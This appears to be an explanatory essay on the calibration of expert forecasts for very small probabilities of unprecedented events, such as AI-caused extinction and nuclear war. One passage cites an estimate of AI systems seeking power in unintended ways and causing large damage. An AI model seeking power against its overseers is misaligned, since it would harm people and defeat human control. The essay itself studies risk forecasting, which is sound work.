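# Are domain experts calibrated when judging very small probabilities of unprecedented events?

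## What it means to be calibrated about something that has never happened

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities she states. Anyone with a few years of records can check this for rain forecasts. Governments, insurers and research funders also want probabilities for events that have never happened, such as a new kind of industrial disaster or the extinction of humanity, and they tend to ask experts. The answers are often below 1%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call these "micro-probability judgments" and recommend that even seasoned professionals practice before attempting them.

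In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). One question asked for the probability that artificial intelligence would, by 2100, drive humanity extinct or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median answer was 3% among 29 domain experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, according to the summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The domain experts had professional or research knowledge of AI. The superforecasters were generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions whose outcomes were soon known. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* credits both groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future".

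The two medians differ almost eightfold. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither camp shifted the other much in four months of argument. Nobody yet knows which group is nearer the truth. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments first identified superforecasters, dealt with vague punditry by making people forecast measurable events with deadlines, then waiting for the results. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is a poor way to test forecasts of human extinction.

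### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose it rains on one day out of ten. One forecaster gives each day a 10% chance of rain. One of her ten forecasts comes true, so she is perfectly calibrated on this tiny record, but her forecasts don't distinguish the wet day from the dry ones. A second forecaster gives the wet day 30% and each of the nine dry days 20%. He has perfect discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. But he is poorly calibrated, because it rains on none of the days he puts at 20%, and his ten forecasts add up to 2.1 expected wet days when there is only one.

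The forecaster who always answered 10% was quoting the base rate, which is how often an event happens in a class of comparable cases. Resin's *Calibration in Context* (2026) describes such a forecast as calibrated, though it "does not discriminate at all". Philip Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) had already noted that someone who gave the long-term frequency of rain as their forecast every day would pass a calibration test.

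*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) starts from a 1998 theorem by Foster and Rakesh Vohra. The theorem shows that a forecaster who knows no meteorology can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, by adjusting to past outcomes. Good calibration therefore doesn't prove expertise. Forecasters show knowledge by sorting well, which means giving the same forecast to days that really are alike. Foster and Hart would judge experts by the Brier score, which penalizes both poor sorting and poor calibration.

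A forecaster's miscalibration is easier to correct than an inability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If it rained on 40% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain, her listeners can read her 70% as 40% from then on, without losing what she knows about which days are alike. The same correction doesn't help if she can't tell which days are more likely to be rainy. Improving calibration alone can even reduce accuracy. Resin reexamined one method of correcting the probabilities of image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories. With a hundred categories, the method removed more than 90% of the measured miscalibration, but the share of photographs classified correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

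All of this requires known outcomes. Listeners can correct a forecaster's 70% chance of rain to 40% only because somebody counted the wet days, and a test of discrimination needs at least one event that happened to compare with those that did not. Human extinction has never happened, so forecasts of it can't be corrected or tested in these ways.

### What the probability of a single event can mean

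The probability of a single event can be a frequency, meaning the share of some class of comparable cases in which the event happens, or a degree of belief, meaning how confident somebody is that it will happen. Recht (2026), in *Matters of Degree*, observes that people switch between the two without noticing because both obey the same axioms. For example, meteorologists run many simulations of the atmosphere, count those in which it rains on Sunday, and present the resulting frequency as a degree of belief that it will rain.

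If probability is a frequency, the probability of extinction by 2100 runs into what philosophers call the problem of the single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a coin that is tossed exactly once. Its frequency of heads is 0 or 1, even if the coin is fair. This century will also happen only once. To calculate a frequency, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to treat as comparable, and the choice is difficult even when there are many cases. *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates this with its author's chance of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker, and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the share who reach 80 presumably differs from class to class. Richard von Mises, who developed one version of the frequency theory, accepted that "probability of death"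 means nothing when applied to one person.

A probability of 3% makes sense for an event that can occur only once if it is taken as a degree of belief. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined degrees of belief by betting. A person believes in an event to degree 3% if 3 cents is the price at which she would buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar should the event occur. The definition fits extinction poorly, because nobody would be left to collect. The theory requires her probabilities to be coherent, meaning that no one can sell her a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This is a weak requirement, since an expert who says 3%, a superforecaster who says 0.38% and someone who says 90% can all meet it.

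In 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed checking beliefs against the world by judging the habits that produce them. If someone habitually concludes that yellow toadstools are unwholesome, the best degree of belief for them to have is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Calibration is the same idea applied to forecasters. It is a property of a forecasting habit, observed over many forecasts, so a single forecast of 3% is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

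The XPT figures show how little one outcome would settle. Suppose AI has not caused human extinction by 2100. The median probability of that outcome was 97% among the experts and 99.62% among the superforecasters, so it would favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

A forecaster also cannot show that she is calibrated just by reasoning carefully. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, reviewed theorems on when a coherent person should expect her own forecasts to be calibrated. She should always expect this if she learns the outcomes of all earlier events before making each forecast. Without that feedback, whether she should expect it depends on further assumptions about the events. People who forecast extinction get no such feedback, so we can judge their calibration only from forecasts that they, or people like them, have made about other things.

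### Ways of being unprecedented

How far those other forecasts help depends on what is new about the event. Sometimes very little is new, as when a state defaults on its debt for the first time. Its earlier frequency of default is zero, but other states have defaulted often enough to supply a base rate. Forecasters will disagree about whether to compare it with all states, those with similar debts, or those that borrow in a foreign currency, and their answers will differ. But the disagreement is limited, because each of those classes contains real defaults and anyone can score a forecaster over dozens of states.

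A new machine made of familiar parts is a harder case. Nobody has seen this design of reactor or rocket fail, but engineers can estimate its chance of failure from tests of its pumps and valves. If a pump fails to start 1 time in 100, and so does its backup, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000, provided that the failures are independent. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops both at once, such as a flood, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. Engineers can get the 1 in 100 from tests on single pumps, but those tests are much less useful for estimating how often a shared cause would stop both. So engineers can be well calibrated about every part and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the whole machine.

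People do not agree on a reference class for human extinction. Candidates include species that have died out, inventions that people feared, and meetings between a stronger society and a weaker one. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) tries various classes and ways of combining them, and gets starting probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070 from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas). Freitas Groff considers this a non-speculative case for concern. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the lack of a reference class makes any estimate from past cases unreliable (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, AI as Normal Technology). They do not object to forecasts of AI extinction as an academic exercise, but they would keep the numbers out of public policy.

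The two positions are partly compatible. If we accept Freitas Groff's reference classes, we have reason to doubt a forecaster who answers one in a billion or 90%, but they don't help us choose between the XPT groups' estimates of 0.38% and 3%. Even the averages that Freitas Groff reports range from about 0.03% to 4%, which includes both estimates, though those averages are for a deadline thirty years earlier than the XPT's.

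Some forecasters break the event into steps, much as an engineer estimates how likely a new machine is to fail from the failure rates of its familiar parts. Hadshar cites an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied 65%, 80%, 40% and 65% to reach a chance of about 14% that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and do damage on the order of a trillion dollars. The engineer got the failure rate of a pump from observing pumps, but each of Carlsmith's four numbers is itself a degree of belief about something that has not happened. Breaking the event into steps makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but it doesn't add outcomes to check their estimates against.

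### Better than other people, and right

Experts are calibrated if the probabilities they give match how often things happen. They can fail at this and still be more accurate than laypeople, which can be tested by putting the same questions to both groups and scoring the answers. Suppose that some kind of accident happens in 1 of every 1,000 years of operation. Experts who put the yearly chance at 1 in 100 are much closer than laypeople who put it at 1 in 10, but their estimate is still ten times too high. A regulator deciding whom to consult cares mostly about how the two groups compare, but needs an accurate probability to decide how thick to build a wall.

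Accuracy on ordinary questions may not carry over to very small probabilities. After years of practice and correction, a person may reliably distinguish 30% from 40% and still have no feeling for the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, because people treat both as "no" in daily life. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, after 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved, correlations between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-run risk were close to zero. These early results do not settle whether accuracy carries over, and it may for some people. But the more accurate participants did not lean toward either high or low estimates of the risk, so their records give no reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%.

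Asking about smaller disasters of the same kind narrows the gap between the forecasts we can test and the ones we care about. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause various harms, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People can observe whether the lesser harms occur and score those forecasts. It is still uncertain whether skill at forecasting a thousand deaths carries over to forecasting the end of humanity, though the gap is smaller.

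AI complicates the question because many researchers' estimates of catastrophe are not very small. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes a survey of 738 AI experts that found a median of 5% for a long-run outcome as bad as human extinction. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the mean forecast for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, and AI accounted for about 3 points of it, according to a revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, by contrast, is below the 1% line.

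These people answered somewhat different questions, with deadlines ranging from ten years to none, and an "extremely bad" outcome need not be extinction. Even so, the groups disagree about whether extinction by AI has a very small probability, so different evidence is relevant to their estimates. Forecasters have given 5% and 10% to a great many ordinary events, and researchers can count how many of those happened. A 5% estimate of extinction at least falls in a range where such counts exist, though the events counted were nothing like extinction. There is much less of this data around 0.38%, where a forecaster can be wrong by a factor of ten for a long time before anyone notices.

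## How much evidence it takes to check or estimate a very small probability

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of a long series of unrelated events, and the true chance of each is 1%. Her estimates are too low by a factor of ten, but nobody can tell until some of the events happen. The chance that none of n events happens is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. Someone who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one event would therefore need to follow 299 of her forecasts. If the true chance were 0.1%, they would need to follow 2,995.

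One event in 299 cases isn't much evidence against her, because a forecaster who was right about the 0.1% would see at least one event in about 26% of such runs. A better test is to follow 628 forecasts and reject the 0.1% estimate if three or more of the events happen. This test catches the error 95% of the time if the true chance is 1%, and wrongly rejects the estimate less than 3% of the time if the true chance is 0.1%. A car insurer can easily collect 628 cases, but no expert on catastrophes has anywhere near that many resolved forecasts of unrelated disasters.

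Nearly all of the evidence comes from the events that happen. Each case without an event favors a probability of 0.1% over 1% by a factor of only 1.009, while a single event favors 1% by a factor of ten, so it takes about 254 cases without an event to cancel one event. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, proves more generally that the effective sample size for forecasts of extreme values is the number of times the outcome falls beyond a forecast, however many observations there are. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) reports a similar result from simulations, in which adding more cases without events, with the number of events fixed, did not help standard tests detect a relationship between two variables.

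Smaller errors take far more data to detect. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, compared a forecast that gives each of 10,000 map cells a 0.1% chance of an earthquake with one that gives each cell a third of that chance. More than 12 active cells would decide the comparison in favor of the first forecast, fewer than 2 would decide it in favor of the second, and any number in between would be inconclusive. Even if 0.1% is exactly right, we should expect only 10 active cells, and the chance of more than 12 is about 21%.

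### Correlated cases, long horizons and recording errors

These numbers assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the forecaster gives each of 50 banks a 1% chance of failing each year. After six years she has made 300 forecasts, but banks tend to fail together. If the correlation between any two banks' outcomes in the same year is 0.2, the variance of the number of failures is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8 times what it would be for independent banks. Her 300 forecasts then provide about as much evidence as 28 independent ones, and she would need about 65 years of forecasts to match 299 independent cases.

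Long horizons make this worse because the forecasts overlap. If an expert forecasts in 2026 whether a certain kind of war will happen by 2050, and in 2027 whether one will happen by 2051, a single war in 2040 resolves both forecasts. The true rate probably also changes over several decades, so the early cases are evidence about a rate that no longer applies.

Asking about many different events at once avoids some of this problem. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 varied forecasting questions and look up the answers a few months later. A human forecaster who checked 100 of the recorded answers found one "yes" that should have been "no". That error rate is acceptable for ordinary questions but too high for a test of very small probabilities. If 1% of non-events were wrongly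 recorded as events, events with a true chance of 0.1% would seem to happen about 1.1% of the time. The human check took an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking 2,995 questions would take about 650 hours.

### What the scores reward

Forecasting tournaments rank people by a score. If f is the stated probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the Brier score for one forecast is

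(f − o)²

and the logarithmic score, written so that lower is better, is

−ln f if the event happens, and −ln(1 − f) if it does not.

Both scores are proper, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability p. If she states f instead, her expected score is worse by (f − p)² under the Brier score and by p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) under the logarithmic score.

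A forecaster who says 0.1% when the truth is 1% has a Brier loss of (0.001 − 0.01)², or 0.000081, and a logarithmic loss of about 0.014 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A forecaster who says 50.9% when the truth is 50% has the same Brier loss, because she is also off by 0.9 percentage points. Her logarithmic loss is only about 0.00016 nats, almost ninety times less than for the tenfold error.

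Forecasting 0.1% for a 1% event worsens a Brier score by only 0.000081 on average, which is negligible in a tournament. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, superforecasters led its ForecastBench leaderboard with a Brier score of 0.086, and the best AI systems had 0.103. That gap is about 210 times the loss from the tenfold error. Even if every question in a tournament concerned a 1% event, someone who always said 0.1% would finish only 0.000081 behind someone who always said 1% on average, and chance would usually matter more. Tournaments also contain few such questions. Bosse's team had planned to discard questions with forecasts below 2% or above 98% as trivial, and kept them only because there were so few.

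A forecast of zero can get a better expected Brier score than a small positive one, even when the event is possible. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. A forecaster who calls it impossible gets a better expected score than one who says 1 in 400, because 0 is closer to 0.001 than 0.0025 is. Jewson thinks the second forecast is a reasonable attempt and the first a failure, and wants meteorologists to replace the Brier score with a logarithmic one. Serafini and colleagues show more generally that, for any true probability below one half, a forecast of zero gets a better expected score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. They think the choice of score should depend on the task, and suggest the logarithmic score where overconfidence could lead to deaths.

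For very small probabilities I would side with Jewson, but the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says zero and turns out to be wrong, so people who run forecasting systems sometimes cap it. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training AI forecasters, points out that a cap makes the score improper. The cap removes the incentive for honesty at the same small probabilities for which the logarithmic score seemed better. If every probability below 0.001 counts as 0.001 when the event happens, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.0005 does best to say zero, because she gains a little if the event doesn't happen and loses nothing extra if it does.

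Using a scoring rule with a harsher penalty also doesn't make up for having few events. In the earthquake example, the number of active cells is the only feature of the data that affects the difference between two forecasts' scores, and it took the same counts to tell which forecast was better with the Brier score as with the logarithmic score.

### Judging forecasts by the disasters that happened

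After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to show that always predicting calamity is a good strategy when people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe.

They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible prediction each time, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to that prediction. Over all the outcomes, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. When the researchers kept only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35.

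A forecaster who gives a 1% chance every year to an event that really has a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, but in the year it happens she looks worse than a colleague who says 50% every year. To find out which of them is calibrated, we have to check all the years in which each made a forecast, including those when the event didn't happen. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the resulting incentive to exaggerate. Forecasters face no penalty for an exaggerated warning while the event fails to occur, because nobody checks, and they get credit when it does occur.

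Before any disaster has happened, the bias is in the opposite direction. Coelho examined the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard test of whether one forecaster's average score is significantly better than another's. On ordinary days the less cautious forecaster scores slightly better, by an amount known in advance. If there have been no bad days yet, the record contains only these small advantages, so the test favors the less cautious forecaster whether or not he is really better. Coelho then applied the test to risk forecasts for seven stock indices in windows of 250 days, each of which would contain about six bad days if the forecasts were calibrated. Of the significant results in favor of the less cautious model, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those in favor of the more cautious model.

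Forecasters who said "almost certainly not" about an unprecedented event will have the better record until it happens. The XPT superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk was lower than the experts' 3%, so it would score better in each year without an extinction, even if 3% were correct.

### Testing calibration in the tails

Better scores would not solve the problem. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved that, for any proper score, a forecast can badly misjudge the most extreme outcomes and still have an expected score almost identical to that of the true distribution. This has led statisticians to separately test the tails of forecasts, meaning the far end of the range of outcomes, such as the heaviest rainfall.

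*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) divides the test into two parts. The first checks occurrence by setting a high threshold, such as 15 millimeters of rain in a day, and comparing the sum of the forecaster's probabilities of exceeding it with the number of days on which it was exceeded. The second checks severity by taking only the days above the threshold and testing whether the amounts of rain were distributed as the forecaster predicted. A tail-calibrated forecaster passes both tests as the threshold rises.

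One study compared two statistical corrections of raw weather forecasts, using 81,548 one-day-ahead rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. Both corrections improved overall calibration. The first scored about 1% better on the usual measure, so anyone relying on that score would have chosen it. But its distribution had too thin a tail, so it underestimated the heaviest downpours and was badly miscalibrated for extreme rain. The second used a distribution designed for extremes and was much better calibrated in the tail.

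The test could find something because roughly 400 of those 81,548 cases were above 15 millimeters. Researchers have since tried to calibrate the tails while training forecast models, as in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025), and to correct them afterwards. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) found that with very few extreme cases, a correction can improve the calibration of severity and still make the forecasts of extremes worse. Its method therefore leans toward leaving the forecast unchanged when such cases are scarce.

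These tools suit rainfall, because wet days and floods can be measured on the same scale and wet days are plentiful. They could in principle help with pandemics or wars, which also vary in size, though the largest ones might have different causes from the rest. Tetlock and the risk writer Nassim Taleb disagree, among other things, about whether yes-or-no forecasts are of much use when severity matters most. If a yes-or-no question is about an event with no smaller versions, there are no observations above the threshold to test.

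### Estimating from a count of zero

Sometimes there is no forecaster to check, only a period in which the event has not happened. For example, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. What can we infer from those roughly 80 years about the chance of a nuclear war next year?

A run of n years without the event gives an upper bound on its yearly chance, p. If the years are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.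 For 80 years, the rule gives 3.75%, and the exact calculation gives 3.7%.

This is a worst case at 95% confidence, so it is a poor best guess. A best guess usually starts from a prior, a distribution describing what somebody believes about p before seeing the record. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Updating that prior on n quiet years gives a distribution proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. Its average is 1/(n + 2), a formula called the rule of succession. For 80 years, that is 1/82, or 1.2%. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. Updating it on the same record gives an average of 0.5/(n + 1), which is 0.62% for 80 years.

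An analyst has to choose what counts as one trial, since the past 80 years can be treated as 960 one-month trials or 8 ten-year trials. The table gives each result as a yearly probability of nuclear war, assuming the risk stays constant.

| Unit counted | Quiet trials | Upper 95% bound | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 960 | 3.7% | 1.24% | 0.62% |
| Year | 80 | 3.7% | 1.22% | 0.62% |
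| Decade | 8 | 3.7% | 1.05% | 0.57% |
| 80 years | 1 | 3.7% | 0.51% | 0.36% |

The exact upper bound doesn't depend on the unit of time. The two best guesses hardly change between months and years, but they fall a good deal when the whole period counts as one trial. The unit matters more for longer forecasts. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years and want to estimate the chance of another decade without one. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3, while the other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. They disagree because a prior that is flat over the yearly chance of an earthquake is not flat over the chance per decade.

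Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that gives the same answer whatever unit of time is used. After T years without an event, the chance of another t years without it is 1/(1 + t/T). By this formula, the chance of nuclear war is 1.2% in the next year and 50% in the next 80 years. They warn that the formula assumes one imaginary event in the record, so its estimates will be too high for any event we had good reason to think rare from the start.

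*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* takes up this objection with the same example. In 1950, just after a second country had acquired nuclear weapons, Laplace's rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in the first year. The post suggests replacing 1/(n + 2) with 1/(n + M + 2) and choosing M to give a sensible starting probability, such as one based on how often the two strongest powers have gone to war. After 80 years without nuclear war, the estimate for the next year is 0.76% if M is 50 and 0.09% if M is 1,000. The estimate depends mostly on M, which is a judgment about history and politics.

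Prior knowledge is easier to come by in one medical example. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Starting from a prior centered on that figure, they got a best estimate of 0.022% and an upper 95% value of 0.11%. The rule-of-three bound is about eighty times this best estimate, though both use the same 167 patients.

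They also show that overestimating a small probability isn't always cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the parents had used the rule of three to estimate the test's false-positive rate, they would have put the chance that she had the disorder at 1.8%. A prior informed by medical experts gave a lower false-positive rate, which raised that chance to 5.3%.

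Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, prefer a simpler best guess of 2/(5n), which would give 0.5% for nuclear war. All of these figures are defensible, and we can't choose between them using the 80-year record alone. The record does rule out some high estimates. *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, a Wikiversity page and so a weak source, lists earlier estimates of the yearly chance that range from one in a million to 7%. If 7% had been right throughout, the chance of 80 years without a nuclear war would have been 0.3%. At 0.7% it would have been 57%, and at one in a million almost 100%, so the record provides little evidence for choosing between those two estimates, although they differ by a factor of 7,000. *Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability* (2026) similarly concludes that, without assumptions about the distribution,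 no procedure can certify that a risk is low from a clean record too short to have revealed the danger.

### Near misses and chains of steps

Near misses are more common than disasters, so counting them provides some data. *Time to extinction of civilization* (2019), another Wikiversity page, uses the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and a 1983 incident in which a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack. The two were 21 years apart, and by 2019 another 36 years had passed without a comparable incident. One new incident in 57 years is a rate of about 1.8% a year. The page assumes that such an incident has a 45% chance of leading to nuclear war, which gives a yearly chance of about 0.8%.

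Hardly any data supports the 45%. Neither of the two incidents led to war, which is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an escalation chance of anything up to 78%. If the chance is 1%, the yearly risk falls to about 0.02%. Near misses are also hard to interpret. The 1983 alarm shows that warning systems fail, but also that an officer can recognize a false alarm, and people who stress one or the other will choose very different escalation chances. Governments keep many incidents secret, so the count is uncertain too.

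Breaking an accident into steps can reduce the amount of data needed. Showing directly that a pump and its backup fail together less than 1 time in 10,000, with 95% confidence, takes about 30,000 trials without a joint failure, but an engineer can estimate each pump's own failure rate from a few hundred. However, the backup's trials have to come from cases where the first pump has already failed, and a new system may have no such cases. Someone then has to rely on judgment, as Carlsmith did for all four of his steps.

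Errors in those judgments multiply. If the estimate for each of four steps is double the true probability, the product is 16 times too high. Quigley and colleagues object to putting a rule-of-three bound on every step for the same reason, since the combined figure is then far more pessimistic than 95% confidence suggests. A forecaster who leaves out a whole route to the disaster underestimates its probability. The model that connects the steps can also be wrong, which is a common reason why calculated risks differ from what happened.

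There is some evidence that breaking a question into subquestions helps with ordinary forecasts. When Bosse and colleagues had AI forecasters work through subquestions first, the forecasters' Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. But the event happened in 29% of the questions in the full set, and better forecasts of very unlikely events would hardly have changed the Brier score.

### Records that only survivors can read

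Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, so the rule of three suggests that the yearly chance of extinction from long-standing natural causes is below about 1 in 100,000. This estimate doesn't cover risks from new technologies. The record it relies on is also problematic, because nobody would be here to count the years if humanity had died out.

Suppose an extinction risk has existed for 80 years, and one hypothesis puts it at 1% a year while another puts it at 0.01%. The chance of surviving the 80 years is 45% under the first and 99% under the second, so survival favors the second by a factor of 2.2, unless we treat the existence of an observer as given. In that case the factor is 1 and the record can't help us choose between the hypotheses, because anyone alive to examine it will find that humanity has survived, whichever hypothesis is true.

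Some philosophers reject that last step because they think a person's own existence is also evidence, and that she should favor hypotheses on which people like her are more likely to exist. This restores the factor of 2.2. More years of survival won't settle the disagreement, because it is about how to reason from one's own existence.

Nuclear war is an intermediate case, since it would probably leave survivors who knew it had happened. Suppose it would leave a tenth as many people to look back as there would be without a war. If we again take the existence of an observer as given, and weight the outcomes under each hypothesis by how many observers they leave, the 80 years without nuclear war favor a yearly chance of 0.01% over 1% by a factor of about 1.1.

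One way around the problem is to use evidence that people could have seen whether or not the risk was high. Craters on the Moon record asteroid impacts that killed nobody, and the fossil record shows how long other species lasted. Near misses are less reliable because, if histories with many nuclear crises were the most likely to end in extinction, survivors would tend to find fewer crises in their past than they should expect given the true risk.

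## Experiments on how the question changes the number

When an event has no precedent, researchers have to ask people for its probability, and the answer can depend heavily on how they ask. The Forecasting Research Institute found this when it put some of the XPT's questions to the public, surveying 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a paid survey site. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The 2% falls between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, so at first the public seemed to agree broadly with both groups.

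The institute then asked people from the same sample again, but first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, according to the institute's research director in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The new question lowered the two estimates by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

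It is hard to tell which change mattered most, because the second survey replaced percentages with "1 in X", added the examples, and made people think about the question again. The examples probably had some effect, because when the institute removed the rarest ones in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people might be badly miscalibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low. The "1 in X" format doesn't always make risks look smaller. In experiments on medical risk, people who read that a disease affects "1 in 100" perceive a higher risk than people who read "10 in 1,000".

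The relative sizes of the risks differed much less between the two surveys. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first and 50% in the second. People seem to have had a fairly stable idea of AI's share of the danger but almost no idea of how large the danger was.

A rough check suggests the second set of answers was too low. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so a typical one has roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in any 78-year period. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but 1 in 15 million is more than a thousand times lower than that rate, which doesn't include the added risk from nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI. There is no equally simple check on the 5%.

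All of these respondents were members of the public. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. Their estimates would probably change less, since many of them already had a number in mind and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even if the second format lowered the experts' estimate by a factor only a hundredth as large as the public's, their 3% would become 1 in 200,000.

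Professionals can also use a percentage to express an attitude. Karger recalled a *New York Times* podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, then answered about 15%.

### Random error near zero

People who hold the same belief will still give somewhat different numbers, because they misread the question, round, or change their minds from one day to the next. These errors roughly cancel out near the middle of the scale, but they can't near zero, because an answer of 0.1% can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points but can rise by almost 100. Psychologists call this the end-of-scale effect. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, cite it as one of two reasons why forecasts are too moderate. The other is that forecasters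 make their forecasts less extreme when they feel they are missing information.

Suppose everyone in a survey believes that an event has a 0.1% chance, but 1 respondent in 100 picks a number at random between 0% and 100%. The average answer will be about 0.6%, six times what they all believe. The median will still be about 0.1%, which is a good reason to report medians, as the XPT did. But the median will also be wrong if most respondents make the same mistake.

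Erev, Wallsten and Budescu pointed out in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (1994) that the same judgments can look too extreme or too moderate, depending on whether researchers group them by the stated or the true probability. Suppose a forecaster judges 3,000 events: 1,000 with a true chance of 10%, 1,000 with 1%, and 1,000 with 0.1%. Each forecast is equally likely to be right, ten times too high, or ten times too low. Her forecasts for the events with a true chance of 1% average 3.7%, so she seems to exaggerate. But of the events she gave a 1% chance, 3.7% happen, because a third of them had a 10% chance. Her 1% forecasts are therefore too low, and lowering them would make them less accurate.

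The mix of events matters too. If there were 100 events with a 10% chance, 1,000 with a 1% chance and 10,000 with a 0.1% chance, only about 0.27% of her 1% forecasts would come true, so those forecasts would be too high. Anyone who wants to correct a 1% forecast therefore needs to know how common truly rare events are among the things people ask about, and nobody knows this for unprecedented disasters.

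### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Analysts can adjust forecasts without asking the forecasters anything more. A standard way to do this is the linear log-odds formula, which takes a stated probability p and returns a recalibrated one, p̂:

p̂ = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The name comes from the formula, which multiplies the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), by γ and then adds a constant, ln δ. If δ is 1, a γ above 1 pushes forecasts toward 0% or 100%, and a γ below 1 pulls them toward 50%. Lowering δ below 1 lowers every forecast.

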